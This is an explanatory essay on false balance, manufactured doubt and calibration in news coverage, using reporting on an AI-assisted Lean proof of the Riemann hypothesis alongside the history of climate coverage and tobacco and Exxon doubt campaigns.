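# False balance and manufactured doubt in public reporting on AI capabilities

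## What false balance, manufactured doubt and calibration mean

News coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) can misinform readers even when every sentence is true. A reporter may give a well-supported finding and a poorly supported objection the same space, which journalism scholars call false balance. A company may spread doubt about a finding because it profits when nobody acts on that finding. Public health scholars call this manufactured doubt, and a reporter who quotes it passes it on. A writer may also promise or threaten more than the evidence supports, which is hype. The best-known cases come from climate change and tobacco, where scientists largely agreed but many readers thought they didn't. AI is harder to cover because experts agree on some questions and disagree widely on others, and because the right answers can change within months.

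### A proof and its coverage

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many considered the most important open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the points at which the zeta function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge published the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

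The communities that build Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had vetted Mathlib's wording of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same output file. Two independent tools had found the theorem in his code identical to Mathlib's wording. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the exported proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled without an error. Few capability claims, meaning statements about what an AI system can do, get support this strong.

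Suppose a reporter is assigned a story about the proof a week later. The reporter could give half the article to the Lean maintainers and half to a commentator who holds that language models only rearrange old text and so cannot have proved anything. This would be false balance, because readers would come away thinking that mathematicians dispute the proof, even though both quotations were accurate. The reporter could also accept the proof and add that AI will cure every disease within a few years, which would be hype. Or a rival company, worried about its share price, could pay a consultant to suggest that all the checkers share a hidden bug, knowing that it has no grounds for this, and the reporter could print the suggestion as a concern among experts. The rival company is invented, and nothing in the coverage of the Riemann proof points to such a campaign.

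The real coverage went wrong in smaller ways. *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, reported on the day of the announcement that nobody had independently verified the claim. That was reasonable to write that evening, although Sutherland's log shows that an independent checker had accepted the full proof about an hour before the story appeared. Timing doesn't excuse *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026), which appeared thirteen days after the certification under a line that understated the result by still referring to an employee's "claim to have solved" the problem. A caption in the same article gave the proof's length as 250,000 pages. Alpöge had withdrawn that figure eleven days earlier, saying it was a joke, as *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof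 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) had reported. The real length was about 60,000 pages, and neither of the article's errors looks deliberate.

### Direction and intent

Two questions separate the three kinds of distortion: whether a report overstates or understates something, and whether anyone meant it to.

Terzian (2025), in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, defines false balance as portraying a disagreement as if the parties had equal or comparable standing as sources of knowledge when they do not. In terms of evidence, the reporter presents two positions as comparably supported when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. This pulls readers towards the middle, so the direction of the error depends on which side is weaker. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary* gives the example of vaccines. When reporters quote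 "both sides" about a safety problem that researchers have shown does not exist, they make the danger look larger than it is. The glossary distinguishes this from breast cancer screening, where the evidence may really conflict and a reporter should cover the conflict. Giving both sides is a mistake only when the evidence is lopsided. Reporters who make this mistake usually don't intend to mislead; they are trying to be fair, often against a deadline.

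Manufactured doubt is intentional by definition. *The science of spin* describes it as deliberately altering and misrepresenting knowable facts to promote an agenda, and lists among its practitioners asbestos companies, drug companies that obscured how addictive opioids are, and the American National Football League on brain disease in players. The party that spreads the doubt gains if nobody acts on the finding, and the effect is to make the evidence for it seem weaker than it is. A reporter who repeats the doubt may not share that intent. According to *The Policy Dystopia Model*, an article on the politics of the tobacco industry, news organisations frequently reported "controversies" about tobacco science uncritically. An article that does this can be false balance committed in good faith and also help to spread manufactured doubt.

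Intent is also hard to establish from outside. The tobacco companies' internal files eventually revealed theirs, but outsiders seldom have comparable evidence for AI. A critic who sincerely but wrongly believes that language models cannot reason is not manufacturing doubt. A financial interest doesn't prove much by itself either. Alpöge made his announcement one day after Anthropic's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). He acknowledged that people might view the timing cynically, but the timing does not affect whether the proof is valid.

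Hype is exaggeration, whether hopeful or fearful, deliberate or accidental. *Cutting Through the AI Hype* (Coyne, 2026) applies the word to both promises of an end to work and predictions of human extinction. The essay, written in January 2026 for public service organisations, also shows how a warning against hype can understate what AI can do. Coyne described machine learning, the method behind current AI, as good at finding patterns for jobs such as predicting text and detecting spam, but less effective at tasks that need nuanced judgement. She placed the field near the point where the gap between speculated and actual abilities is widest. Ten months later, Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Her advice to ask sellers for independent performance tests holds up much better than her account of what the technology could do.

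### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident people are in a set of claims and how often such claims prove true, so it provides a single measure for errors in opposite directions. Suppose a weather forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days. She is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of those days, overconfident if it rains on only 50, and underconfident if it rains on 90. More generally, a person is well calibrated if, for every probability *p* they use, a share of about *p* of the claims they assign it to come true.

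A single outcome can't prove a forecaster wrong, whether she is predicting rain or progress in AI. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls that superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, had put a 10% probability on AI or anyone else solving another of the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of the year. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. The proof arrived weeks before the deadline. But events with a 10% probability should happen about one time in ten, so this result alone doesn't show that the forecasters' estimate was wrong. Only a long series of scored forecasts could show whether progress in AI regularly surprises them.

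The same test applies to readers, though they rarely put numbers on their beliefs. Suppose ten stories each cover a different capability claim, backed by evidence as solid as the Lean checks, and each story sets one believer against one doubter. If all ten claims are true and a reader gives each a 50% chance, that reader is underconfident by 50 percentage points. Another reader who sees ten enthusiastic product announcements and feels 95% sure of each is overconfident by 35 points if only six are accurate.

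Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster could say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but the forecast wouldn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. People also need to be more confident in true claims than in false ones. If a reporter uses the word "claims" for every announcement, checked or unchecked, readers can't tell which ones were checked.

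### Four questions that AI stories mix

Much of the confusion in AI coverage comes from treating four questions as one: what AI systems can do now, how fast they are improving, how they affect science, work and society, and how dangerous they are.

In August 2026, three months before the proof, an unreleased version of Claude made progress on a neighbouring problem. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's relevant zeros lie where Riemann predicted, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Anthropic stated that the model had not resolved the Riemann hypothesis itself. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* told readers that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before, and quoted the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who saw no path from these methods to a proof. The article described Claude's result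 carefully and correctly, but a reader who used it to judge the pace of progress would have been badly wrong by November.

The effects of a proof are a separate matter from its correctness. On the day of the certification, Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, accepted the proof and granted that nobody yet knew how or why it worked, but still declared that it "changes everything". The checks support accepting the proof but have no bearing on whether it changes everything. Landymore instead stressed that the proof is close to unreadable and that many mathematicians doubt the usefulness of such work. That is a fair question about effects, and Landymore did report the certification, but someone who saw only the headline could easily mistake it for doubt about whether the proof is correct.

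Inferring danger from the proof takes a longer leap. The subheading of Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) went straight from the proof to the possible beginning of "advanced super intelligence". Williams was more careful and left the question open. He reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the risks of AI, likened the news to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of enriched uranium. He then gave the contrary possibility, that the intelligence needed for such a proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming.

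The right balance depends on the question. A computer can settle whether a proof is valid, so giving a doubter equal space on that point misleads readers. No such check exists for how dangerous future systems will be, and informed people disagree about it, so a story that quotes several views may be accurate. In *The media reckons with AGI*, a prediction for 2025, Hashim feared that journalists were repeating the mistakes of climate coverage by dismissing the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as marketing. AGI means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Hashim's complaint is sound, since a company's motive for saying something does not make it false. His parallel with climate is weaker, because he was writing about a forecast and conceded that the people who expected AGI soon could be wrong.

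A few facts about present ability can serve as a reference point. As of December 2026, frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, can solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. OpenAI's models resolved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, solved the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow in September, and produced 706 significant results that the company released together in October. The Riemann proof followed in November. The models can also work for days with little help. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, largely on its own. They can manage teams, as Claude did in August when it tried 650 unsuccessful ideas and delegated the vetting to 60 copies of itself. They are also practical programming tools, and Sutherland used Claude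 Code to run his checks on the Riemann proof.

### Why readers depend on reporters

Hardly any readers can confirm this themselves. Alpöge used a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released, so people who try the public chatbot are testing a different version. The proof is public but hard to understand. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that he did not yet understand it, and that he trusted the computer that checked it because it is so much pickier than he is. Newspaper readers also have to rely on the reporter's description of what the proof checker found.

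Terzian illustrates such a reader's position with a story about a painting. Someone finds an unsigned canvas among a grandmother's belongings and takes it to the only two painting experts in a university department. One says that a famous artist painted it and the other disagrees. The owner cannot tell which expert is more credible, and sensibly suspends judgement. News audiences are often in the same position. A report that experts disagree is what philosophers call higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about the state of the evidence, and it may be the only such evidence that lay readers have on a specialised subject. If the reporter leaves out that one expert speaks for nearly the whole field, a reader can reason impeccably and still reach the wrong conclusion. Telling people to think more critically does not help much, because they were never given the missing fact. Some may become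 more cynical instead. *The Policy Dystopia Model* describes readers of tobacco coverage who concluded that a scientific study could be found to support any position.

In Nieman Reports' *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting*, the journalism scholar Sharon Dunwoody proposed that reporters describe the competing views accurately, and also find out and tell readers where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies at that moment. They would not have to decide who is right. For the Riemann proof, reporters could have supplied the missing fact by adding one sentence saying that dozens of people have compiled the code, independent checkers accept the proof, and mathematicians are still working out why it succeeds.

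## Why reporters give both sides, and what this did to climate coverage

A reporter who wants to say where the evidence lies has to be able to judge it, and few newspapers employ anyone who could read a proof in Lean. Quoting two people who disagree is quicker and safer. Journalism scholars call this habit of giving space to opposing sides, as a sign of fairness, the balance norm. Researchers have studied it most closely in coverage of climate change, sorting thousands of newspaper articles by how they describe its cause. Balance badly distorted American coverage in the 1990s but had become rare in leading newspapers by 2006, a change that people who cite the older research often miss.

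### How a reporter ends up with two quotations

Suppose a reporter in 1995 has until six o'clock to write about rising temperatures. One scientist tells her that burning coal and oil is warming the planet. Another tells her that the warming is natural. To say who is right, she would have to read the research and find out which objections other scientists had already answered, and she has neither the time nor the training. She can, however, quote both scientists accurately and give them similar space. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) quotes two earlier media researchers who called balance "a surrogate for validity checks".

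Quoting the other side also protects the reporter. If a reader, an editor or a senator accuses her of taking sides, she can point to the quotation. In 1972 the sociologist Gaye Tuchman described objectivity as a "strategic ritual", a set of routines that journalists can cite in their own defence. Reporters can still fear seeming partial when they no longer doubt the facts. According to Dunwoody, science journalists feel unable to tell their audience that one claim is holding up better under scrutiny than another, even when the difference is enormous.

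Reporters can also more easily persuade an editor to run a story about a disagreement. When thousands of scientists slowly come to agree, there is hardly an event to report, while one professor who says they are all wrong offers a character, a conflict and something new. *When quotes matter* (2014) reports an online experiment in which science communicators found a climate press release more newsworthy when it quoted an outside expert who introduced controversy. Boykoff (2007) concluded that in American newspapers and television from 1988 to 2004, the pursuit of personalities, drama and novelty led journalists to rely more on authorities and on quoting both sides.

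A reporter may quote a weak source knowing it is weak. In 1995 the communication scholar James Dearing compared newspaper coverage of three maverick scientific theories, one of them about the cause of AIDS, with a survey of the reporters who had written it. The reporters knew the mavericks did not represent credible science, but their neutral articles gave the mavericks credibility.

A reporter who gives both sides still has to decide which two to quote, since any question has cranks whom newspapers ignore. In 1990 the political scientist W. Lance Bennett proposed that American journalists "index" the range of opinion in their stories to the range they hear in mainstream government debate. Reporters see officials every day, and officials have the power to act, so their disagreements look like the ones that matter. Other views tend to drop out of the news when leading politicians agree, but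 a split among those politicians makes both positions respectable. On a scientific subject, this can happen without any change in the evidence.

Climate coverage fits this account fairly well. In 1988 George H. W. Bush campaigned for president on a promise to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect", and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, gave a speech warning about warming. American newspapers cited scientists more than any other source that year. By 1989 and 1990 they were citing government officials more often than scientists, and those officials often used the arguments of a few dissenting scientists. From 1990 most articles on the cause of warming gave both sides. The timing doesn't prove that politicians caused the change, because industry groups were organising against climate policy in the same years. Politicians' statements also seem to affect readers.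 *When experts talk, does anyone listen?*, Merkley's 2019 doctoral thesis, analysed more than 26,000 climate stories and found that Americans were more skeptical about climate change, and more divided by party, when the news contained more cues from party leaders. This correlation over time held after Merkley controlled for other likely causes.

### American newspapers from 1988 to 2002

The best-known evidence of false balance comes from the Boykoffs' content analysis, which coded a sample of news articles by fixed rules and counted the results. They searched the Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times, the Washington Post and the New York Times for "global warming" and found 3,543 news articles, excluding editorials, letters and other opinion pieces. They took every sixth article, 636 in all, and compared the coverage with the position of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change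 (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC held that human activity was contributing to the warming.

Of these articles, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming. Boykoff and Boykoff coded 53% of them as balanced, meaning they gave roughly equal attention to the human contribution and to the idea that natural fluctuations alone could explain the warming. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution, 6% presented both but emphasised the doubts, and the remaining 6% gave only the human contribution. In total, about 94% of the articles mentioned the dissenting view. The Boykoffs considered the 35% closest to the science, so they did not treat every mention as an error. Those articles included the dissenters but made clear that the evidence was against them.

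In 1995, for example, a Washington Post story reported a lack of international consensus on the causes of warming. It quoted Piers Corbyn, who ran a private forecasting firm in London and predicted that by 2000 people would probably regard the greenhouse theory as the biggest scientific gaffe of the century. The Boykoffs used the word "bias" to mean a gap between the coverage and the science, and they blamed that gap on reporters' professional habits rather than partisanship.

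Their second result has held up less well. They also coded 367 articles on what governments should do, and found that 78% gave similar attention to urgent, mandatory measures and to cautious, voluntary ones. They counted this as bias too, arguing that scientists agreed on the need for immediate and mandatory action. *boykoff revisited* (2008), a post on the blog Inkstain, accepts that the Boykoffs found real problems in how journalists described the science, but objects that they confused the science with what people ought to do about it. The objection is sound, because measurements can show that emissions warm the planet, but the choice between a tax, a ban and a voluntary scheme also depends on costs and on who should bear them. The journalist Ross Gelbspan, whom the Boykoffs quote in support, had made the same distinction. He called balance a fundamental check on biased reporting in political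 and social matters, but a problem when applied to science. The 53% is therefore good evidence of false balance, unlike the 78%.

An earlier post on the same blog, *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), disputes the claim that balance had distorted public understanding, citing surveys that repeatedly showed Americans accepted that greenhouse gases were altering the climate. A count of articles can't settle that question because it measures only what newspapers printed. Finding out how balanced stories affect beliefs takes experiments on readers.

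### How balance receded

Newspapers largely dropped the habit sooner than its reputation suggests. Maxwell Boykoff repeated the count for later years and found that balanced articles fell from more than a third of American newspaper coverage in 2003 to about 3% in 2006. Coverage in the British papers he examined did not diverge significantly from the science during those four years.

*Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, including Boykoff, 2021) examined articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Two people coded each of the 4,856 articles. Of the 2,662 that took a position on the cause of climate change, 90% portrayed humans as the main cause, just under 6% gave human and natural causes equal weight, and about 4% denied or minimised the human role.

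Accuracy varied by year and by newspaper. It was lowest in 2010, at 82%, just after hackers released climate researchers' private emails in the affair known as Climategate, and highest in 2015, at 96%, the year of the Paris Agreement. The Guardian was accurate in 95% of its articles and the Toronto Star in 97%, but the figure was only 71% to 73% for the conservative National Post in Canada, Daily and Sunday Telegraph in Australia, and Daily Mail and Mail on Sunday in Britain. Bohr (2020), in *Reporting on climate change*, found that political leaning and circulation affected which climate topics 52 American newspapers emphasised.

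Comparing the old 53% with the new 6% slightly exaggerates the fall. McAllister and colleagues included letters and editorials, left out the Wall Street Journal, and could code an article as accurate if it took human-caused warming for granted while discussing, say, a Senate bill. But Boykoff's figures for 2003 to 2006, which are more comparable to the original count, show the same steep decline. Researchers still cited the 2004 paper 808 times between 2016 and early 2021, often as evidence of a continuing problem. McAllister's team asked people to stop making such blanket statements. Anyone who warns that AI coverage is repeating the mistakes of climate coverage should likewise say which decade of climate coverage they mean.

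### What replaced it

Contrarians, people who publicly dispute the scientific consensus on climate change, still appeared in the news after reporters stopped balancing the two sides. *Beyond false balance* (Brüggemann and Engesser, 2017) examined 936 articles from 2011 and 2012 in 25 news outlets in Germany, India, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. It checked each for four statements: the planet is warming, humans are the main cause, the effects will be harmful, and emissions must fall. Only 2% to 4% of the articles challenged any given statement, and fewer than five treated one as an open debate. But contrarians appeared in 173 articles, almost one in five, and journalists quoted them more than twice as often as they quoted the IPCC.

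In 69% of those 173 articles the writer was negative about the contrarians, for instance by pointing out that they had no expertise in climate science. Brüggemann and Engesser call this "dismissive quotation". One of their examples is a Guardian blog post about three British members of parliament who had voted against a climate law that 600 others supported. The post quoted one of the three, called them "a fringe within a fringe", and replied "yawn" to another doubter's claim that warming had stopped. Writers who sympathised with contrarians tended to make the arguments themselves without quoting anyone. Counting quotations can therefore mislead. Left-leaning newspapers quoted contrarians in 20% of their articles and right-leaning ones in only 6%, although the right-leaning papers challenged the science far more often.

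The study describes the change as a move from balanced to interpretive journalism, in which reporters tell readers what to make of the people they quote. Reporters seem to have learned the subject. *Between Consensus and Denial*, Brüggemann and Engesser's survey of climate journalists in the same five countries, found that they shared the scientific consensus, most strongly among those who wrote the most. It also found that 70% wanted to put contrarians in critical context instead of ignoring them. The article sample probably makes the change look more complete than it was, because it left out anyone who had written fewer than two relevant articles, which favours specialists, and did not include Fox News or talk radio.

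The BBC was slow to make the change official. In 2011 the geneticist Steve Jones reviewed its science coverage for the BBC Trust, then its governing body, and concluded that programme makers applied the impartiality rules too rigidly and gave undue attention to marginal opinions. Six years later the former chancellor Nigel Lawson wrongly told listeners of a BBC radio programme that global temperatures had fallen over the past decade, and the presenter did not correct him. In September 2018 the BBC's director of news, Fran Unsworth, sent journalists new guidance. In it, the BBC admitted that it got climate change wrong too often, and said that an impartial report did not need to include someone who denied climate change, just as a football report did not need someone who denied the final score. The guidance still allowed skeptics to take part in debates about how fast and how severe the changes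 would be and about what governments should do. It therefore distinguished science from policy more clearly than the Boykoffs had.

Dismissing contrarians has a drawback, because they still take up space in the story. AICGS's *A farewell to balance*, an essay on the American climate debate, warns that journalists may still be leaving too little room for disagreements among people who want to tackle the problem. A reader of the Guardian post would have learned that three politicians were wrong, but little about whether the law they had opposed was any good.

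### Counting people instead of arguments

*Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* (2019) reached a more alarming conclusion by a different method. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling searched about 100,000 articles, published online and in print between 2000 and October 2016, for the names of 386 contrarians and the 386 most-cited climate scientists. The abstract reports that contrarians appeared in 49% more articles than scientists. Two narrower counts complicate that figure. One was limited to 30 mainstream outlets, and the other compared the 224 contrarians who had published at least one paper on climate with the 224 most-cited scientists.

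| People compared | Outlets | Articles with contrarians | Articles with scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 386 in each group | All | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| 386 in each group | 30 mainstream | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| 224 published researchers in each group | All | 16,670 | 15,896 |
| 224 published researchers in each group | 30 mainstream | 1,619 | 2,235 |

The contrarians' lead came largely from blogs and small websites, and from people who were not researchers. Among published researchers in mainstream outlets, the scientists were ahead by 38%. Petersen and colleagues still consider this lead too small, because the scientists' papers had more than seven times as many citations.

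The list of contrarians drew immediate criticism. It combined speakers at conferences of the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that opposes climate regulation, with lead authors of a report that disputes the IPCC's findings and people profiled by DeSmog, a website that tracks climate disinformation. In *The latest travesty in ‘consensus enforcement’* (2019), Judith Curry, a climate scientist who was on the list, objected that it mixed researchers with journalists, politicians and Rex Tillerson, a former chief executive of ExxonMobil. She also pointed to Scott Denning, a scientist who supports the IPCC consensus and had gone to a Heartland conference to say so.

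Much of this criticism is right. A site that tracks public denial will mostly profile people who are already in the public eye, whereas a heavily cited scientist may never speak to a reporter. In *Addendum*, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020) conceded that showing contrarians to be more visible would be "tautological given our group selection criteria", and said they were really interested in comparing visibility with scientific standing. They added that they had classed the eight people who qualified for both lists as contrarians, which changes little in groups of 386. A bigger problem is that they counted every mention alike. The Guardian's "yawn" would have counted as visibility for a contrarian, and Brüggemann and Engesser's results suggest that many mainstream mentions were of that kind. Petersen's team also read 2,256 articles from six large outlets, and only about 7% of them featured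 people from both lists. The true share of stories pairing a scientist with a contrarian could be higher, because reporters could also quote people on neither list, but the figure gives little support to the idea that mainstream climate stories still routinely did this.

A third way to look for imbalance is to compare whose announcements become news. McAllister and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Rachel Wetts, who found that press releases opposing climate action got about twice as much coverage in three American newspapers as those calling for it. A preference for conflict could produce this gap even if every article described the science correctly.

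### Agreement that goes unreported

News stories can leave out false claims and still not tell readers how many experts agree. Merkley (2020), in *Are Experts (News)Worthy?*, used software and human coders to analyse more than 280,000 news stories on ten issues where scientists or economists largely agree. The stories usually emphasised arguments that matched the experts' position and only occasionally cited contrarian experts, so false balance was not the typical fault on these issues. But even relevant stories rarely included messages from experts, and they indicated that a consensus existed even less often. When they did mention the agreement, it usually appeared among claims and counterclaims by politicians.

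A reader of such coverage might meet mostly correct arguments and still not know whether they came from nearly all economists or about half. Terzian's painting owner lacked this information, and a story can omit it even if it quotes no contrarians. In a tip sheet from The Journalist's Resource, Merkley advises reporters to make a habit of saying when experts broadly agree, because many people hear about these subjects only through the news.

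### The case for balance

Experts sometimes agree on something false. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Two Australians, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, blamed a bacterium, and in 2005 they won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. A newspaper that printed only the majority view would have hidden the better theory from its readers. This is a strong argument against silencing dissenters, but a weaker one for giving them equal standing. A careful reporter in 1984 could have described Marshall and Warren's evidence and added that most specialists were unconvinced. Brüggemann and Engesser recommend leaving dissenters out altogether to free space for better debates. That may be safe for the basic findings of climate science, which have been tested for decades, but as a general rule it would risk hiding correct minority views, especially in a young field.

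Balance also restrains the reporter's own opinions. Brüggemann and Engesser matched 62 journalists' survey answers with their articles and found a correlation of 0.49 between how far each journalist accepted the climate consensus and how far their writing supported it. Most of them were right about the science, so their interpretations helped readers. But Christopher Booker, a Daily Telegraph columnist, had the same freedom to interpret the science, and he wrote almost half of the British articles in the sample that challenged the consensus. The balance norm would have constrained both him and the Guardian's blogger. Readers who let journalists judge the evidence need a way to check those judgements, such as a named assessment or a survey of experts.

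Climate science has many subfields, each with large uncertainties, and Curry argues that contrarians do useful work by checking alarming claims. That is a good reason to quote a qualified critic on how much a given region will warm, but not to present the human cause of warming as evenly disputed. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) went further in *Journalistic Balancing Act?*, which described the Boykoffs' paper as essentially "a case for censorship in favor of special interests". Giving a weak claim less space is not censorship, and CEI had a stake in the question because the Boykoffs had named it among the corporate lobby groups that shaped American climate policy.

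Economic theory offers a subtler defence of quoting both sides. *Special Interests and the Media* (Shapiro, 2014) models a journalist who reports expert opinion to a voter, while two rival interest groups can pay to find advocates with credentials who will put their case in the press. Such advocates are easier to find when experts really are divided, so the voter can reasonably infer that the question is open if both sides have plenty of them, and has reason to doubt it if an industry can't produce a single credible scientist. Under those conditions, quoting both sides is informative even when the journalist can't judge the science.

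Voters can't infer how divided experts are from news that quotes both sides if one side can afford to find an advocate whatever the experts think. Suppose that a regulation would cost an industry $10 billion and that only one qualified scientist in a hundred doubts the need for it. The industry would gain by spending $1 million to find and promote that scientist. The news would then quote one expert on each side whether the profession was split 50 to 50 or 99 to 1, and voters couldn't tell which. Shapiro concludes that competition between interest groups is most likely to reduce what voters learn when the economic stakes are large and scientists are likely to agree.

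## How tobacco and oil companies manufactured doubt

American cigarette companies began paying advocates like those in Shapiro's model about sixty years before he described them. Lawsuits and leaks later exposed the companies' internal files, letting historians and a court trace the plan from its first meeting. Researchers have since examined the files of the oil company Exxon, whose scientists forecast global warming accurately while its executives told the public that such forecasts were unproven. Much of the research that cigarette companies promoted was sound, and a simple mathematical model shows how promoting only selected true results can leave people believing something false.

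### The cigarette makers' research committee

In December 1952 Reader's Digest, then the world's largest-circulation magazine, published "Cancer by the Carton". The next year doctors in New York reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours, and national newspapers carried the result. *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, by the philosophers Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), reports that the cigarette companies panicked and presents a model of what they did next.

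On December 14, 1953, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton the next day, according to Trinity College's *Fake News*. The firm's president, John Hill, thought that denying the evidence would look self-interested. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Hill & Knowlton*, he advised the companies to demand more science and publicize a major scientific controversy, so that the public would think nobody yet knew whether smoking was harmful. Hill also wanted them to pay for medical research. The historian Allan Brandt, quoted in PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science*, says this "implied that existing studies were inadequate or flawed" and made the companies look like participants in science instead of its opponents.

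The public first saw the plan on January 4, 1954, when the companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. Court papers quoted in *TIRC Announced* estimate that it was aimed at 43 million Americans. In the opening line, the companies wrote that the mouse experiments had given "wide publicity to a theory". They promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", according to the text reproduced by PBS. They also promised a joint research committee, with a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" in charge and a board of scientists who had no stake in the industry. A company that didn't know whether its product was dangerous might have made the same promises.

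Hill & Knowlton ran the new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. A prominent geneticist, C. C. Little, became its scientific head. His deputy, Robert Hockett, came from a foundation that sugar companies had set up in 1943 to fund research favourable to sugar, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. In 1954 the committee sent a booklet, *A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy*, to 176,800 doctors, and 15,000 copies to editors, reporters, columnists and members of Congress. These figures come from *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, as quoted in the notes to *The Parrot and the Igloo*. A poll two years later found no noticeable alarm among the press or the public, though it couldn't show that the booklet was the reason.

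The committee seems to have read the science fairly. Forster, Bowden and colleagues assessed how it reviewed published studies of tobacco and health from 1954 to 1964, and judged the work "reasonably comprehensive, responsive, and unbiased". This counts against the common view that the committee was only a front. But it doesn't clear the companies, because it is harder for them to plead ignorance if their own committee was following the research well.

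Later memos are more explicit about the purpose. In 1969 someone at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product". According to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, the writer suggested that the company add arguments to its cigarette advertisements. The writer reasoned that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind, and a means of "establishing a controversy". The writer added that once there was a controversy, the company could "put across the real facts about smoking and health". The memo is good evidence of a plan to create doubt, but it doesn't prove that the writer privately thought cigarettes were deadly.

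Fred Panzer, who handled public relations for the industry's lobby group, the Tobacco Institute, described the strategy to the group's president in 1972. In a passage SourceWatch reproduces, he wrote that the industry had defended itself for nearly twenty years by "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". By his account, then, the strategy began around the time of the Plaza meeting. He listed encouraging "objective scientific research" as part of it. Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer had a similar view of the research committee, by then renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research* quotes him calling it the "best and cheapest insurance the tobacco industry can buy".

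### What the court found

The United States government sued the major cigarette makers in 1999 under a law written to fight organised crime. Gladys Kessler, a federal judge in Washington, held a nine-month trial, heard 84 witnesses and delivered *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), a ruling of more than 1,600 pages. In a *Memorandum Opinion* (2016) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, she recalled that the ruling contained over 4,000 findings of fact. The government had proved by "overwhelming evidence", she wrote, that the companies ran a racketeering enterprise. She found a scheme to defraud consumers in most, but not all, of the areas the government had listed.

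Kessler found that the evidence against smoking grew between 1953 and 1964, but scientists did not reach a consensus until the Surgeon General, the government's leading spokesman on public health, published his report in 1964. A reporter who wrote in 1955 that scientists hadn't settled the question was therefore right, but the companies were already being dishonest, because they denied and distorted a link that their own internal documents recognised. After 1964, a reporter who gave a company scientist and a cancer researcher equal standing was also misleading readers.

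Kessler imposed only minor sanctions on the companies because an appeals court had limited her powers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. Philip Morris responded that the law and the evidence did not support her ruling. In 2009 an appeals court upheld the cigarette makers' liability but struck out parts of her order, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA*. Kessler had also ordered the companies to publish corrections in newspapers and on television. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* notes that these ran in 2017 and 2018, more than sixty years after the Frank Statement.

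### Exxon's forecasts and its public statements

In 2015 journalists uncovered memos showing that Exxon's scientists had warned managers about global warming since 1977. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked the accuracy of the company's forecasts in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers and found 16 temperature forecasts dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of these, usually with academic partners, and had taken the other four from outside research. For each forecast, they compared the predicted warming with measured temperatures from its publication until 2019, or until the forecast ended.

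Exxon's forecasts averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 academic and government forecasts from the same era. Ten of Exxon's 16 forecasts, or 63%, matched the measured warming within the margin of error. Some graphs contained several forecasts for different amounts of carbon dioxide. Counting each graph or table once raises the share to 83%.

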